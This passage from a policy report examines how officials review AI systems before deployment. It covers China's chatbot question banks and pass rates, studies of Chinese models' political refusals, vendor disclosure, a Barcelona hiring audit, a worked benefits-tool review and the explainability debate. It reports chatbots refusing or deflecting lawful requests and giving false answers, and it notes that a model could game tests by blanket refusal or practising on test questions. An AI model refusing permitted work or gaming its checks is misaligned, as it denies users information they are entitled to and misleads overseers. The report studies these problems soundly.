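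The critics are right that the order's definition is not testable as written, but the Energy Department's version shows that an agency can make neutrality specific enough to test. The agency has to choose the topics, decide which questions have a factual answer and state how much unevenness it will accept. These are value judgements. An official could make them before the purchase by writing 50 pairs based on the agency's own work, reading each competing model's answers and recording which were acceptable and why. A vendor's model card cannot replace this work, because the vendor does not know what the agency's staff and the public will ask.

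## China: regulators test chatbots against set questions before public release

Chinese officials question a chatbot directly before its developer may offer it to the public, whereas American agencies mostly read a vendor's documents before they buy a language model for their own staff. The Chinese technical standard is far more specific than the American neutrality rule because it turns the state's judgement about acceptable answers into question sets and pass rates.

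### What a provider must file, and who tests the model

The legal basis for this testing is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services (*生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法*), which the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, issued with six other government bodies in 2023. The measures took effect on 15 August that year and cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. A company that only uses a model internally is exempt.

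*Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) summarises the main duties. Article 4 requires services to uphold "core socialist values" and bans content that incites subversion or separatism or harms the nation's image. The last category could include much accurate criticism. Under Article 17, providers whose services could influence public opinion or mobilise people must complete a security assessment and file with the regulator before launch. In practice, this requirement applies to nearly all public chatbots, according to ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*.

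The provider first tests its own model or hires an outside firm to do it. The national cybersecurity standards committee's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (technical document TC260-003, 2024) requires three people to sign any in-house report: the company's legal representative, the person in charge of the safety assessment and the person in charge of its legal part. A provider can report that it fails some requirements if it explains why and how it plans to meet them, so the authorities still have to decide what to accept.

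The provincial cyberspace office then passes the filing to the national regulator, according to *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, the Guangzhou government's guide for local companies. ChinaTalk reports that the authorities test the model themselves in several rounds, whereas an older registration scheme for algorithms is largely a formality. The consultancy Tech Jacks Solutions estimates in *CAC Filing System* that filing takes three to six months. Its web page is weak evidence, but the estimate seems plausible for repeated testing and review at two levels of government.

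A company that builds its chatbot on someone else's filed model only has to register the chatbot with the provincial office. This avoids repeating the tests, but the company's own standing instructions could make the chatbot answer differently from the model officials tested.

By November 2025, 611 services had completed filing and 306 applications had registered, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment*. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) counts another 48 services and 46 applications in the first two months of 2026.

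Chinese government offices follow separate advice for their own systems. In the *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025), the Cyberspace Administration of China and the National Development and Reform Commission encourage offices to use language models for paperwork, surveillance and forecasting, and urge lower levels of government to use the same systems as higher ones. The guidelines do not specify how an office should choose a model.

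### The question bank and the pass rates

TC260-003 set the original test in February 2024. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued its successor, the national standard GB/T 45654-2025 (*Cybersecurity Technology*, 2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. Both use the same sample sizes and pass rates for a model's answers.

Each provider writes a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks and updates it at least once a month. The standard sets a minimum number of questions for each risk.

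| Group of risks | Number of risks | Examples | Minimum questions in the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating core socialist values | 8 | Inciting subversion, harming the national image, promoting terrorism | 400 |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, gender or age | 450 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing copyright, disclosing trade secrets | 100 |
| Violating other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, invading privacy | 140 |
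| Failing the needs of sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate answers in a medical service | 40 |
| **Total** | **31** | | **1,130** |

Under these minimums, the provider can choose the topics of the other 870 questions. Testers draw at least 1,000 questions at random and have people check the answers. They also use software, such as keyword filters, to check the answers to at least 1,000 randomly drawn questions. In each check, at least 90% of the answers must contain none of the 31 risks.

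A model could pass this part by refusing every question, because a refusal seldom contains a prohibited statement. The standard therefore adds two more banks of at least 500 questions each. One contains questions the model must refuse, covering the 17 risks in the first two groups. The other contains questions it must not refuse, on subjects such as China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender, age and health. Testers draw at least 300 questions from each bank. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first sample and at most 5% of the second.

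A chatbot has to discuss China's political system, although some questions about it may belong in the bank of questions it should refuse. Deciding which bank each question belongs in is the value judgement. The standard lists the topics, but the provider writes the questions and has to guess which ones the authorities would want refused.

The two limits would not produce equal numbers of errors in use. Suppose people ask a chatbot 100,000 questions, of which the state wants it to refuse 1,000. A model that only just met both limits would answer 50 of those and refuse 4,950 of the 99,000 legitimate questions, which is 99 wrongful refusals for every prohibited question answered.

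The national standard also requires each question bank to cover every language the service supports, which the 2024 document did not. It sets no minimum number of questions per language, so a provider could comply with very few questions in some languages.

### What a 90% pass rate establishes

If 900 out of 1,000 randomly drawn answers pass, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000) = 0.019, or 1.9 percentage points.

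The pass rate for the whole bank is therefore probably between about 88% and 92%. If the bank has only 2,000 questions, the sample covers half of it and the margin of error shrinks to about 1.3 points. A model slightly below the standard can still pass. A model that would pass 89% of a very large bank has about a one-in-six chance of reaching 900 on a single sample, and would have about a 42% chance if its provider could draw three samples and submit the best.

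The overall rate is also a poor measure of any single risk. If a 2,000-question bank has 50 questions on inciting separatism, about 25 of them would appear in the sample. A model could fail all 25 and still score 97.5%. The standard gives every failure the same weight, so a stereotype about older workers counts as much as a call for ethnic violence. A regulator who considers some failures much worse than others would need a separate pass rate for each type of failure.

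The margin of error applies only to questions drawn from the same bank, not to the public's questions, because the bank is not a random sample of those. Providers write the test questions to provoke bad answers, so a 10% failure rate in the test does not mean that one in ten ordinary answers will break the rules. If 1% of real questions were as difficult as the test questions and the model handled all the others properly, it would fail on 0.1% of real questions. A service answering a million questions a day would still give 1,000 prohibited answers.

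The test could also overrate a model. Rewording a question can change a model's answer, and a question bank that the provider updates monthly may contain nothing about last week's protest. The national standard suggests that providers use a bank of risky questions to improve a model and then test it again. If they use the same questions for the final assessment, the score will partly reflect the model's practice on those questions. The authorities' own tests would be much better evidence if they used questions the provider had never seen.

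### How Chinese models answer political questions

Pan and Xu asked four models from China and five from elsewhere 145 questions about Chinese politics. They took their topics from Human Rights Watch reports, blocked Wikipedia pages and events that Chinese censors had suppressed on social media. They asked most models each question 100 times. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the questions, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The foreign models refused between 0% and 2.8%.

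DeepSeek and Ernie Bot had completed filing by March 2025, according to China Daily's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025). But Pan and Xu accessed the models through a programming interface, so users of the approved services may get different answers.

The answers models did give were sometimes false. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. About 22% of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate by the researchers' measure, compared with 6–10% for the foreign models. The Chinese test might not catch such an answer. The national standard directs providers to improve accuracy but sets no separate pass rate for it. For a general chatbot, the relevant risk is information that is both false and harmful.

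All the models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but language made much less difference than whether the model was Chinese or foreign. The gap between Chinese and foreign models was much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics, which suggests that weaker technology does not explain most of it.

In the preprint *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a more controlled method. They wrote requests for help with lawful, non-violent political activities and changed only the cities and the name of the government. Kimi, for example, offered a practical plan for a petition in a Canadian city but refused for Chinese cities and pointed the user towards official channels. The table shows how often models refused in English.

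| Setting of the request | Four Chinese models | Four American models |
|---|---|---|
| China | 86% | 23% |
| A foreign democracy | 24% | 0% |
| An invented place | 29% | 0.3% |

The Chinese models were also more likely to refuse requests that involved organising people. They refused 54% of requests to mobilise support *for* the government, compared with 24% of requests that only expressed support. Earlier research on Chinese censorship similarly found that censors worry more about collective action than about criticism. But the models also refused 42% of requests that criticised a government without organising anyone. When Liu and colleagues asked the models to classify such requests, the three that completed the task correctly identified 95% of them as not involving mobilisation. Since the models could tell criticism from mobilisation, their developers may have chosen excessive caution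 because answering a prohibited question has worse consequences for them than refusing a permitted one.

In Chinese, outright refusals depended less on whether the request concerned China. The models often deflected, for example by recommending official channels or giving heavily qualified advice. They did this in 23% of their answers in Chinese and 2% in English, though the researchers describe their coding of the Chinese answers as preliminary. This exposes a weakness in the official test, which limits refusals but does not define them. If testers count a deflection as an answer, a model can stay under the 5% limit without helping the user.

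Languages other than Chinese and English also matter. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) reports that DeepSeek and Qwen, another Chinese model, refused to answer questions about political figures most often in Arabic. Some of these refusals may not be censorship, because models sometimes said only that they did not know the person.

None of these studies proves that the filing process caused the refusals. ChatGLM, which refused least among Pan and Xu's Chinese models, was the only one released before the Interim Measures took effect, but its academic origins could also explain its lower refusal rate. Training data probably contributes too. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’*, reports that GPT-4o and Claude Opus, neither of which is a Chinese product, gave answers friendlier to Beijing in Chinese than in English. Liu and colleagues found no statistically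 reliable evidence that Chinese models as a group are especially prone to refuse political requests rather than harmful requests in general. They found much stronger evidence that the same request gets a different response when it concerns China.

### The official justification and the objection on free expression

The first article of the Interim Measures says they aim to promote the healthy development of generative AI, protect national security and the public interest, and safeguard the rights of citizens and organisations. The national standard adds that generative AI has created many new risks and urgently needs a safety baseline. Much of that baseline would be familiar in other countries. Of the 31 risks, 23 fall outside the "core socialist values" group, and that group includes terrorism and ethnic hatred. A defender can also point to the questions that models must not refuse, since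 few other governments limit how cautious a chatbot can be.

These arguments justify testing chatbots for discrimination or invasions of privacy, but they do not justify withholding accurate information about a Nobel laureate or refusing to help with a lawful petition. Under Article 19 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, freedom of expression includes the freedom to seek and receive information. Pan and Xu think the restrictions do most harm to people who know little about politics and ask a chatbot for basic facts. Such users may not realise anything is missing, because the chatbot still gives them an apology, an excuse or a false answer. Developers abroad who build products on Chinese models could also unknowingly pass the restrictions on to their users.

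The people affected by the rules had no obvious part in setting them. The drafting organisations listed in the national standard include DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, several universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, but no group that represents users. Better sampling would not address this, because a more accurate test would enforce the same restrictions more thoroughly. Publishing the questions that chatbots must refuse would at least let users tell whether a subject is banned or the model lacks the knowledge to answer. The standard requires providers to disclose their service's limitations, but not those questions.

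## What reviewers can check before deployment, and what they cannot

Chinese testers work from question banks with set pass rates. Reviewers in the other cases mostly had to decide for themselves what to check, and what they could find out depended on what they had access to.

| What reviewers need | What they can check | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A plain description of the system | Its purpose, the outcome it predicts, the data it uses, the threshold, who bears the errors | The five-year limit in the UK liver score |
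| Test data and an analyst | Error rates by group, the effect of another threshold, answers to sample requests | The liver score's separate model for cancer patients |
| The system in use | How staff respond, changes in the population, the effect of later updates | Amsterdam's correction for nationality |

A plain description can be enough to reveal a serious problem, as it was when the charity PSC Support objected to the liver score's five-year limit. But the fault in the cancer model was found only by comparing predictions.

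If officials can test for a problem using old data, they should do so before a live pilot. In Amsterdam, they could have tested for bias against parents this way.

### Questions to ask before anyone builds the system

Michigan's unemployment agency used a fraud-detection system called MiDAS for more than two years before discovering that it had wrongly flagged over 90% of its cases. *The Situate AI Guidebook* (Kawakami, Coston and colleagues, 2024) argues that many such failures stem from early decisions about what problem a tool should solve. Agencies often discuss the limits of their data only after they have invested in a project, and by then they are reluctant to consider alternatives.

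To encourage earlier discussion, the researchers worked for eight months with 32 people from four American public agencies and three community advocacy groups. The participants included agency leaders, AI developers, frontline workers and advocates for residents. Some of the agencies had already stopped using an AI tool that failed. The participants described how their agencies choose AI projects, then helped write and revise questions that an agency should answer before going ahead with one.

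The guidebook has 132 questions on four topics: goals and intended use, social and legal issues, the limits of the data and model, and how the organisation will govern the system. Participants considered these questions critical but said agencies did not deliberately discuss them. Participants were especially drawn to questions that bring out disagreements between leaders, frontline staff and residents, such as what problem the tool should solve or what makes a decision fair. A panel can discuss most of these questions without a statistician.

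Working through the whole guidebook would take 11 hours at five minutes per question. A panel with less time would have to choose among the questions, and could easily skip the ones its organisation finds awkward. The agencies had planned pilots but not started them when the researchers published the guidebook, so it was too early to know whether using it would lead any of them to drop a bad proposal.

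### How well non-specialists understand error figures

Analysts usually present a tool's errors in a grid of four numbers: correct flags, false alarms, misses and cases the tool correctly left alone. For *Designing Alternative Representations of Confusion Matrices to Support Non-Expert Public Understanding* (2020), Shen, Jin and colleagues showed a standard grid to seven interviewees and 102 survey participants, and almost all of them struggled with terms such as "false positive".

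The researchers then tested five versions on 483 American crowd workers, using results from COMPAS, the re-offending score described earlier. Each person saw one version and answered 11 questions. Replacing technical terms with labels such as "labelled high risk" and "re-offended" significantly improved understanding. A flow chart helped most among the redesigned layouts.

Two of the questions are easy to confuse: what percentage of the people who did not re-offend had been labelled high risk, and what percentage of the people labelled high risk did not re-offend. In Amsterdam, the tool treated one group worse by the first measure and a different group worse by the second, so a reviewer who mixes them up could object to the wrong bias.

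Fairness definitions are harder to grasp. Saha, Schumann and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics*, surveyed 147 people about a rule that requires equal shares of two groups to receive an award or job offer. On average they answered 6.2 of nine questions correctly. A second survey gave each of 349 people one of four hiring rules, with pictures to explain it. After the researchers removed questions that did not measure understanding reliably, the average score was 53%. Most of the original questions had only two answers to choose from, so this is not much better than guessing.

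The hardest rule required equal miss rates, meaning that qualified men and qualified women should be equally likely to be turned down. People given this rule scored 11 percentage points lower than those given the simplest one, after the researchers adjusted for education. Several could not see why an employer would reject qualified applicants at all. Officials would face the same rule if they wanted a tool to be equally likely to miss an endangered child in either of two groups.

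In the first survey, people who objected to the rule answered 7.0 questions correctly on average, compared with 5.5 for those who agreed with it. In the second survey, this link was much weaker, and people's confidence in their own understanding was unrelated to their scores. So a panel member who says a rule is clear and seems fair may not have understood it. A chair could check by asking each member to apply the rule to ten invented cases before the vote.

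Better explanations do not necessarily lead reviewers to agree. *Keeping Designers in the Loop* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2019) presents a set of models built from the records of 3,000 defendants, half of them Black and half white, and an interactive display for comparing the models. Reducing the gap between the two groups' error counts from 158 to 21 raised total errors from 1,253 to 1,651, about three extra errors for each one removed from the gap. Crowd workers who used the display understood such trade-offs better, but they chose very different models from one another. Almost half also changed how much they trusted prediction algorithms, some trusting them more and others less. An agency that gives its review panel clear figures still has to decide what happens if its members disagree.

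*Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* looked at the reasons for such choices. The researchers interviewed eight social-work students, five of whom had worked as social workers, and four parents. In 90-minute video calls, the participants examined invented cases modelled on Allegheny County's data and said whether a fair tool should meet each of three fairness definitions for five characteristics, including the child's age and the family's race.

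| Fairness definition | Share of answers in favour |
|---|---|
| Equal error rates for each group | 67% |
| Equal shares of each group flagged | 43% |
| Leave the characteristic out of the model | 42% |

Twelve people are too few to show what social workers or parents want, but their reasons are informative. Only two wanted the tool to ignore a child's age, and several pointed out that a child who cannot yet talk is at greater risk. They split evenly on whether the tool should consider race. One parent feared that including it could lead to systemic racism, while a student wanted families of colour to get priority because they are disproportionately affected and need help.

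The student's argument makes sense if a high score brings help. In Allegheny, a high score first brings an investigator to the family's home, so the same priority could look like discrimination to the family. Anyone who asks a panel about fairness should first explain what happens to the people the tool flags. The participants also interpreted some questions differently. They became overloaded when two cases differed in many ways, which suggests that a panel should compare cases that differ in only one or two.

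None of these experiments tested officials approving a real system. Officials may do better, since people with a degree scored higher in the second hiring survey. But officials have less reason to admit they are confused.

### What suppliers tell public buyers

Reviewers can use test results only if the supplier provides them. The GovAI Coalition, a group of American state and local governments, asks suppliers to complete a FactSheet with 23 open-ended questions about their AI system. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) analysed 39 completed FactSheets and interviewed nine suppliers and ten public-sector staff. Two researchers with expertise in AI evaluation scored how much each answer disclosed, from 1 (little or nothing relevant) to 3 (substantive).

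Suppliers were best at describing what their product was for, and 16 of the 39 got the top score. Twenty-two got the lowest score on training data, with answers such as "tens of thousands of images". More than half of the FactSheets reported no performance results, and 18 of these mentioned a measure such as accuracy without giving a number. Other suppliers gave a number, such as 90% accuracy "based on internal testing", without describing the test.

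Officials therefore got the most information on the subject they could best judge themselves, and the least on the subjects where they depended on the supplier. Suppliers have reason to hold back because they worry about legal risk and because the coalition publishes many completed FactSheets in a searchable registry, where competitors can read them. Several suppliers saw the document as a chance to advertise. Some buyers do not ask for more information. A city finance specialist told the researchers that she did not care about the programming, only "how does it solve the problem?"

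Reviewers can reasonably ask how much time a product saves, but the answer can be misleading. One supplier reported that its product cut report-writing time by 70 to 90%, which would be true even if many of the reports contained mistakes.

A low score means that a supplier disclosed little, not that its product is bad. Kuehnert and colleagues, who worked in partnership with the coalition's leaders, think that FactSheets are more useful for starting a conversation than for assessing a system. When asked when its system performs poorly, one supplier replied that outcomes "totally depend on the use case". An official could then describe the use case, send the supplier 200 closed cases with the outcomes removed, and ask it to run the system on them.

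### Testing a language model on value questions

An office planning a benefits chatbot might test it with the question "My sister claims benefits and works for cash. Should I report her?" The model could urge the user to report her, explain the procedure without taking sides, or suggest talking to the sister first. The office has to decide which answer it wants, then check whether the model gives it reliably.

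A single good answer is weak evidence, because small changes to a question can alter the answer. In the studies of Chinese models, refusals depended on which country a request mentioned and which language it was in.

The office could write ten value questions, word each in five ways, and ask every version in three languages. At two minutes per answer, one person who reads all three languages could check the 150 answers in five hours. Suppose ten answers are unacceptable, eight of them in Turkish. The failure rate is then 16% in Turkish and 2% across the other two languages. If the people who approve the chatbot saw only the overall rate, which is under 7%, they would miss the problem in Turkish.

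Even if all 150 answers were acceptable, the failure rate on similar questions could still be about 2%. It could also be higher, because the five wordings of a question are not independent tests. Multiple-choice questions are quicker to score, but claimants do not ask them, and a model that picks "neutral" from a list might still write a slanted paragraph.

Some developers also publish documents describing how they want their models to behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution. Such a document can show a reviewer what the developer intended, which is useful because the office might disagree with it. But it is not evidence that the model behaves that way. To check, a reviewer could pick the passages that matter for the office's work, write several requests to test each one, and compare the model's answers with the text.

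If a vague passage leaves two reviewers disagreeing about whether an answer complies, the office needs to write a more specific rule of its own, since more testing would not settle the matter. The reviewers should run all these tests on the finished chatbot, with the office's standing instructions in place.

### A hiring process that looked fair in total

Even a thorough test of a model can miss unfairness that arises elsewhere in the process. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) audits Barcelona Activa, the city's employment service, using about 497,000 records from 2017 to 2022, each matching a candidate to a vacancy. An analyst at the service turns an employer's requirements into keywords and filters, searches a commercial platform called TalentClue, reviews the profiles it returns and sends the employer a shortlist.

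Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. A reviewer who looked only at these totals would probably have approved the system. Shortlisting was less even between women and men.

| Type of vacancy | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted |
|---|---|---|
| Salary below €15,000 | 9.5% | 9.4% |
| Salary of €15,000–24,000 | 7.4% | 9.5% |
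| Salary above €24,000 | 6.7% | 8.1% |
| Part-time | 12.1% | 11.7% |
| Full-time | 9.0% | 11.9% |

Women did as well as men for low-paid and part-time jobs, but worse for full-time and better-paid ones. The records also contained almost nobody aged 55 or over, although this group makes up 15.6% of the city's workforce. The service may have failed to reach older people, or somebody may have removed them from the data.

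The audit could not establish whether the platform, the analysts or the mix of candidates caused these differences. It had no data on qualifications or experience, and 24% of the records lacked the candidate's gender. TalentClue did not reveal how it ranks candidates, and analysts kept no record of their search terms. The hiring totals may also be incomplete, because the service does not systematically collect results from employers.

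The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates also fell, from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, while the overall rate fell from about 18% to 9%. If everyone's chances had halved, the gap would have shrunk to about 3.3 points, so women's chances seem to have improved relative to men's. Galdón-Clavell concludes that agencies need continuous monitoring. Her organisation, Eticas, carries out such audits and so has an interest in that conclusion, but the figures show that an audit in either year would have been a poor guide to shortlisting rates in the other.

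Reviewers could have found some of the risks before the service used the platform. The platform's search page let analysts filter candidates by sex and age, and nobody recorded when they did. Reviewers could have spotted this from a plain description of the process, and the service could then have removed the filters or logged their use. But reviewers could not have measured the gap at each salary level until analysts had used the platform on real vacancies.

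### Time, skills and the power to refuse

British councils have limited capacity for this work. For *Fault Lines*, Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 policymakers, practitioners and charity staff, focusing on services for children with special educational needs. The interviewees described a workforce not ready to use AI responsibly, national principles that gave little concrete guidance, and a lack of agreed definitions and measurements. Earlier research cited in the paper found that most councils rely on general project management rather than a dedicated ethical framework.

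Training reviewers would not solve all of this, because councils also have little leverage over suppliers. One interviewee said that only a few specialist companies serve the local authority market, and that these companies want to add their own AI and charge for it. Another described councils as "at the mercy of vendors" when asking for changes. A council that already runs its children's services on a company's software may be able to refuse a new AI feature only by switching the feature off, if the company allows that, or by replacing the whole system.

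Reviewers also cannot check tools that staff use without submitting them for review. Interviewees reported that council employees secretly used ChatGPT and entered sensitive case notes, despite national guidance against this. A slow approval process may make unofficial use more tempting.

People with relevant knowledge often lack the authority to stop or change a tool. This was true of Amsterdam's Participation Council and Allegheny's call screeners. An agency that wants a real review has to give someone the authority to reject the tool and enough paid time to read the evidence before deciding.

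### A one-day review of an invented benefits tool

Suppose a city pays housing support to 20,000 households and wants a tool to choose which annual renewals staff should check for overpayments. The panel consists of two caseworkers, a manager, a lawyer and two people who receive the support, and a city analyst helps them. Last year staff fully checked 2,000 renewals chosen at random and found overpayments of more than €500 in 200 of them. The supplier has tested the tool on these cases.

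In the morning the panel needs only plain descriptions and case files. It reads 20 of the 200 overpayment cases and finds that the city caused eight of them, so it decides that a flag should lead to a phone call to correct the records, not a fraud interview. It also rejects the use of debt-counselling records, because people might avoid counselling if doing so made them less likely to be checked. The supplier has brought results for a version without those records, and the panel uses these results to choose a threshold.

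| Threshold | Households called | Overpayments found | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 100 | 55 | 45 | 145 |
| 20% | 300 | 110 | 190 | 90 |
| 10% | 700 | 160 | 540 | 40 |

Lowering the threshold from 40% to 20% finds 55 more overpayments but adds 145 false alarms, or 2.6 for each extra overpayment found. Lowering it again to 10% adds seven false alarms for each extra overpayment. Each false alarm leads to an unnecessary phone call. The panel considers 2.6 such calls acceptable but not seven, so it chooses 20%, which would mean about 3,000 calls a year. If a flag led to a fraud interview instead, the panel might reasonably choose 40%.

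The analyst compares the tool's errors across groups at the chosen threshold. Of the 270 households that used an interpreter and had no overpayment, the tool wrongly flagged 54, or 20%. Among the other 1,530 households with no overpayment, it wrongly flagged 136, or 9%. Overpayments were equally common in both groups, so their frequency cannot explain the gap. A caseworker suggests that the gap may arise because the office logs every interpreter booking as an extra contact, and the tool treats frequent contact as a warning sign.

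The panel can require the supplier to remove those bookings from the count, but it cannot know that day whether this will close the gap. It also cannot conclude much about small groups. For example, the sample includes only 18 households with an interpreter, a member over 70 and no overpayment. Even if the tool flagged none of them, its actual false-alarm rate for such households could be as high as 15%.

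By the end of the day, the panel could sign a decision on the purpose, the phone call, the excluded records and the threshold, on condition that the supplier fixes the interpreter problem and repeats the test. Other questions would have to stay open:

- **Staff behaviour:** caseworkers may start to treat a flag as an accusation. A manager could listen to a sample of calls after the first month.
- **Effects on households:** some people may give up their support after a call. Staff would have to follow up with those who do not renew.
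- **Changes in the rules:** new income limits could make past cases a poor guide, so the city would need a fresh test.
- **Supplier updates:** a new version could make different errors. The contract could forbid updates until the supplier has repeated the test and the panel has seen the results.

The panel could limit its approval to the first 500 calls and decide in advance what result would stop the tool. The test suggests that about 63% of calls will find nothing wrong, so the panel might stop the tool if that share exceeds 75%. Staff would also have to check some households that the tool did not flag, to estimate how many overpayments it was missing. In the test, 90 of the 1,700 unflagged households had been overpaid, so a random check of 200 should find about 11.

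## Whether a reviewer can endorse a system without understanding it

In the one-day review described above, the panel chose the tool's purpose and threshold without learning how the software calculated a score. Whether the panel endorsed the tool depends on what a reviewer needs to know. Understanding a system can mean several things, and people often have one kind without the others.

### Aim, behaviour and mechanism

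Suppose a city has too few inspectors to check every rented home for dangerous damp, so it buys a tool that picks which homes to visit.

The head of housing knows the tool's aim and trade-offs. She wants inspectors to find as many dangerous homes as they can, and she accepts up to three wasted visits for each one they find. She has not seen any test results and does not know what raises a home's score.

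A tester knows how the tool behaves. Inspectors visited 400 homes picked at random and found 40 dangerous ones. The tool, which had no access to those findings, flagged 100 of the 400 homes, including 25 of the dangerous ones. But the tester worked from a spreadsheet with a column headed "outcome", and nobody told him what the tool was for.

The supplier's engineer can trace how the software combines a building's age, past complaints and dozens of other details into a score, but she does not know how often the scores are right in this city or what the city will do with them.

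The head of housing needs the tester's results to tell whether the tool meets her limit of three wasted visits per dangerous home. It meets the limit exactly, with 75 wasted visits for 25 dangerous homes. People disagree about whether she also needs to know what the engineer knows.

### The case for approving without the mechanism

Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2020), in *Transparency as design publicity*, argue that the public can judge an algorithm if its owners disclose four things:

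- the goal, and why it is worth pursuing
- how the designers turned that goal into something measurable
- how well the system performs, and how they tested it
- proof that the same rules apply to everyone.

One example is a stadium that uses face recognition to keep out terrorists. If the vendor trained the software only for overall accuracy, the vendor treated letting in a terrorist as no worse than turning away an innocent fan. Once the vendor discloses this, a security expert can object without knowing how the software compares faces.

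Loi and colleagues think that explanations of single decisions are much less useful for this purpose. A bank might tell a rejected applicant that she would have got the loan with £3,000 more income. That may help her reapply, but it assumes that income should count in this way. It also cannot show whether the bank wrongly rejects one group more often, because that pattern appears only across many decisions. In *The Algorithmic Explainability 'Bait and Switch'*, Babic and Cohen (2023) similarly consider such after-the-fact explanations of very little value to policymakers.

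Loi and colleagues also try to justify the decisions that turn out to be wrong. Drawing on the philosopher John Rawls, they argue that if a system pursues reasonable goals well enough and applies the same rules to everyone, each decision it leads to is justified, even if it rests on a wrong prediction. They compare this to a hospital that allocates a scarce treatment by lottery and cannot make an exception for the head physician's son. But much of the argument depends on what counts as "well enough", and somebody still has to decide how many wrong decisions are acceptable.

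Medicine also supports relying on tests. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they are still unsure why lithium stabilises mood. Some treatments with a convincing explanation have harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed this was wrong. If an opaque tool detects more disease than one doctors understand, insisting on the second may lead to more deaths.

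*In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise* (Schliesser, 2026) gives a similar example from physics. Physicists have relied on Monte Carlo simulations, which repeat a calculation many times with random inputs, even when nobody could follow the simulations in practice.

Kroll (2018), in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, argues that no system is wholly beyond understanding. Somebody decided that the system was fit for its purpose, and a reviewer can ask why. In safety-critical fields, developers write these reasons down in an "assurance case", a document meant to convince a sceptical expert that the system works as intended. Kroll calls it malpractice for whoever controls a system to use inadequate technology, and does not accept the system's complexity as an excuse.

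This is a good answer to an agency that says nobody could have known. It is less helpful to a reviewer whose supplier will not give its reasons, since she cannot work them out herself, but it does give her good grounds for refusing to sign.

### The case that endorsement needs more

Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, separate two problems that people often confuse. Sometimes nobody can follow a model's rules, and sometimes the rules are clear but nobody can see why they make sense. For example, one study found that employees who had installed their own web browser stayed in their jobs longer than those who used the one that came with the computer. An employer could easily understand a hiring rule based on this finding and still not know whether the rule was justified.

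People usually fill this gap with intuition, which can mislead them. Selbst and Barocas describe a model that was supposed to tell wolves from huskies but relied mainly on snow in the background. While writing their article, they both remembered this finding but disagreed about which animal had been in the snow, and the two versions would have made equally convincing stories.

They therefore want developers to record why a model has the rules it has. The record should cover the developers' values and constraints, the options they rejected and how staff will use the results.

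Suppose a lender's model uses social media data, and Black applicants sue because it rejects them more often. An engineer asked why the data matters might only be able to say that it predicts default. But a record might show that the team tested the model with and without the data, and that including it made the gap between racial groups smaller. A court could weigh that reason for using the data even if nobody knows why the data predicts default.

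A reviewer could read such a record without understanding the mechanism, so Selbst and Barocas are closer to Loi and colleagues than they first appear. The main differences are that Selbst and Barocas also want the record to include the rejected options, and they think experts should still look inside the model because they may notice problems that statistical tests miss.

The Regulatory Review's *Procuring the Algorithmic State With Better Policy Analysis* summarises Mulligan and Bamberger's argument that American administrative law forbids arbitrary and capricious policy decisions and requires agencies to reason transparently. An agency that lets a vendor decide how to treat gender has not reasoned about that question.

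The Loomis case shows how this ignorance can protect a system. In 2017 the US Solicitor General conceded that the use of gender in sentencing scores raised "a serious constitutional question". He nevertheless advised the Supreme Court not to hear the case, because it was unclear how COMPAS accounted for gender, and the court declined to hear it.

Wisconsin said the tool compared each offender with a group of the same gender. Suppose a woman's answers place her in the riskiest 10% of women but only the riskiest 30% of all offenders. She then looks more dangerous when compared with other women than when compared with all offenders. An official who knew only that the tool "predicts reoffending" would not have known about the comparison by gender, so she could not have endorsed it.

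The best argument for looking at a system's mechanism is that one step of a calculation can contain a hidden value judgement. But the official needs a description only of that step and its effects.

In *Why Value Judgements Should Not Be Automated*, their evidence to a British inquiry into standards in public life, Nyrup, Whittlestone and Cave argue that opaque systems make it harder for public services to be open, and therefore for public servants to be accountable and exercise proper leadership.

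With the damp tool, the head of housing can address part of this concern by deciding herself how many wasted visits are acceptable and leaving only the prediction to the software. This is harder with a chatbot, because its answers may contain value judgements that no official has considered.

### When the system has learned something else

A system can do well in tests without having learned what its approvers wanted. Selbst and Barocas describe a model trained on past pneumonia patients that rated people with asthma as less likely to die. Those patients had died less often because they had gone to hospital earlier and received faster, more focused treatment. But a hospital that used the scores to decide whom to send home could have endangered people with asthma.

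Testing the model on other past patients would not have revealed the problem, because those with asthma had been protected by the same extra care. A doctor who saw that asthma lowered the score would have noticed the problem at once. A reviewer could also have found it without looking inside the model, by asking what care the patients in the data had received. The model correctly predicted who would die *after normal treatment*, but it would be a mistake to use that prediction to decide who needs treatment.

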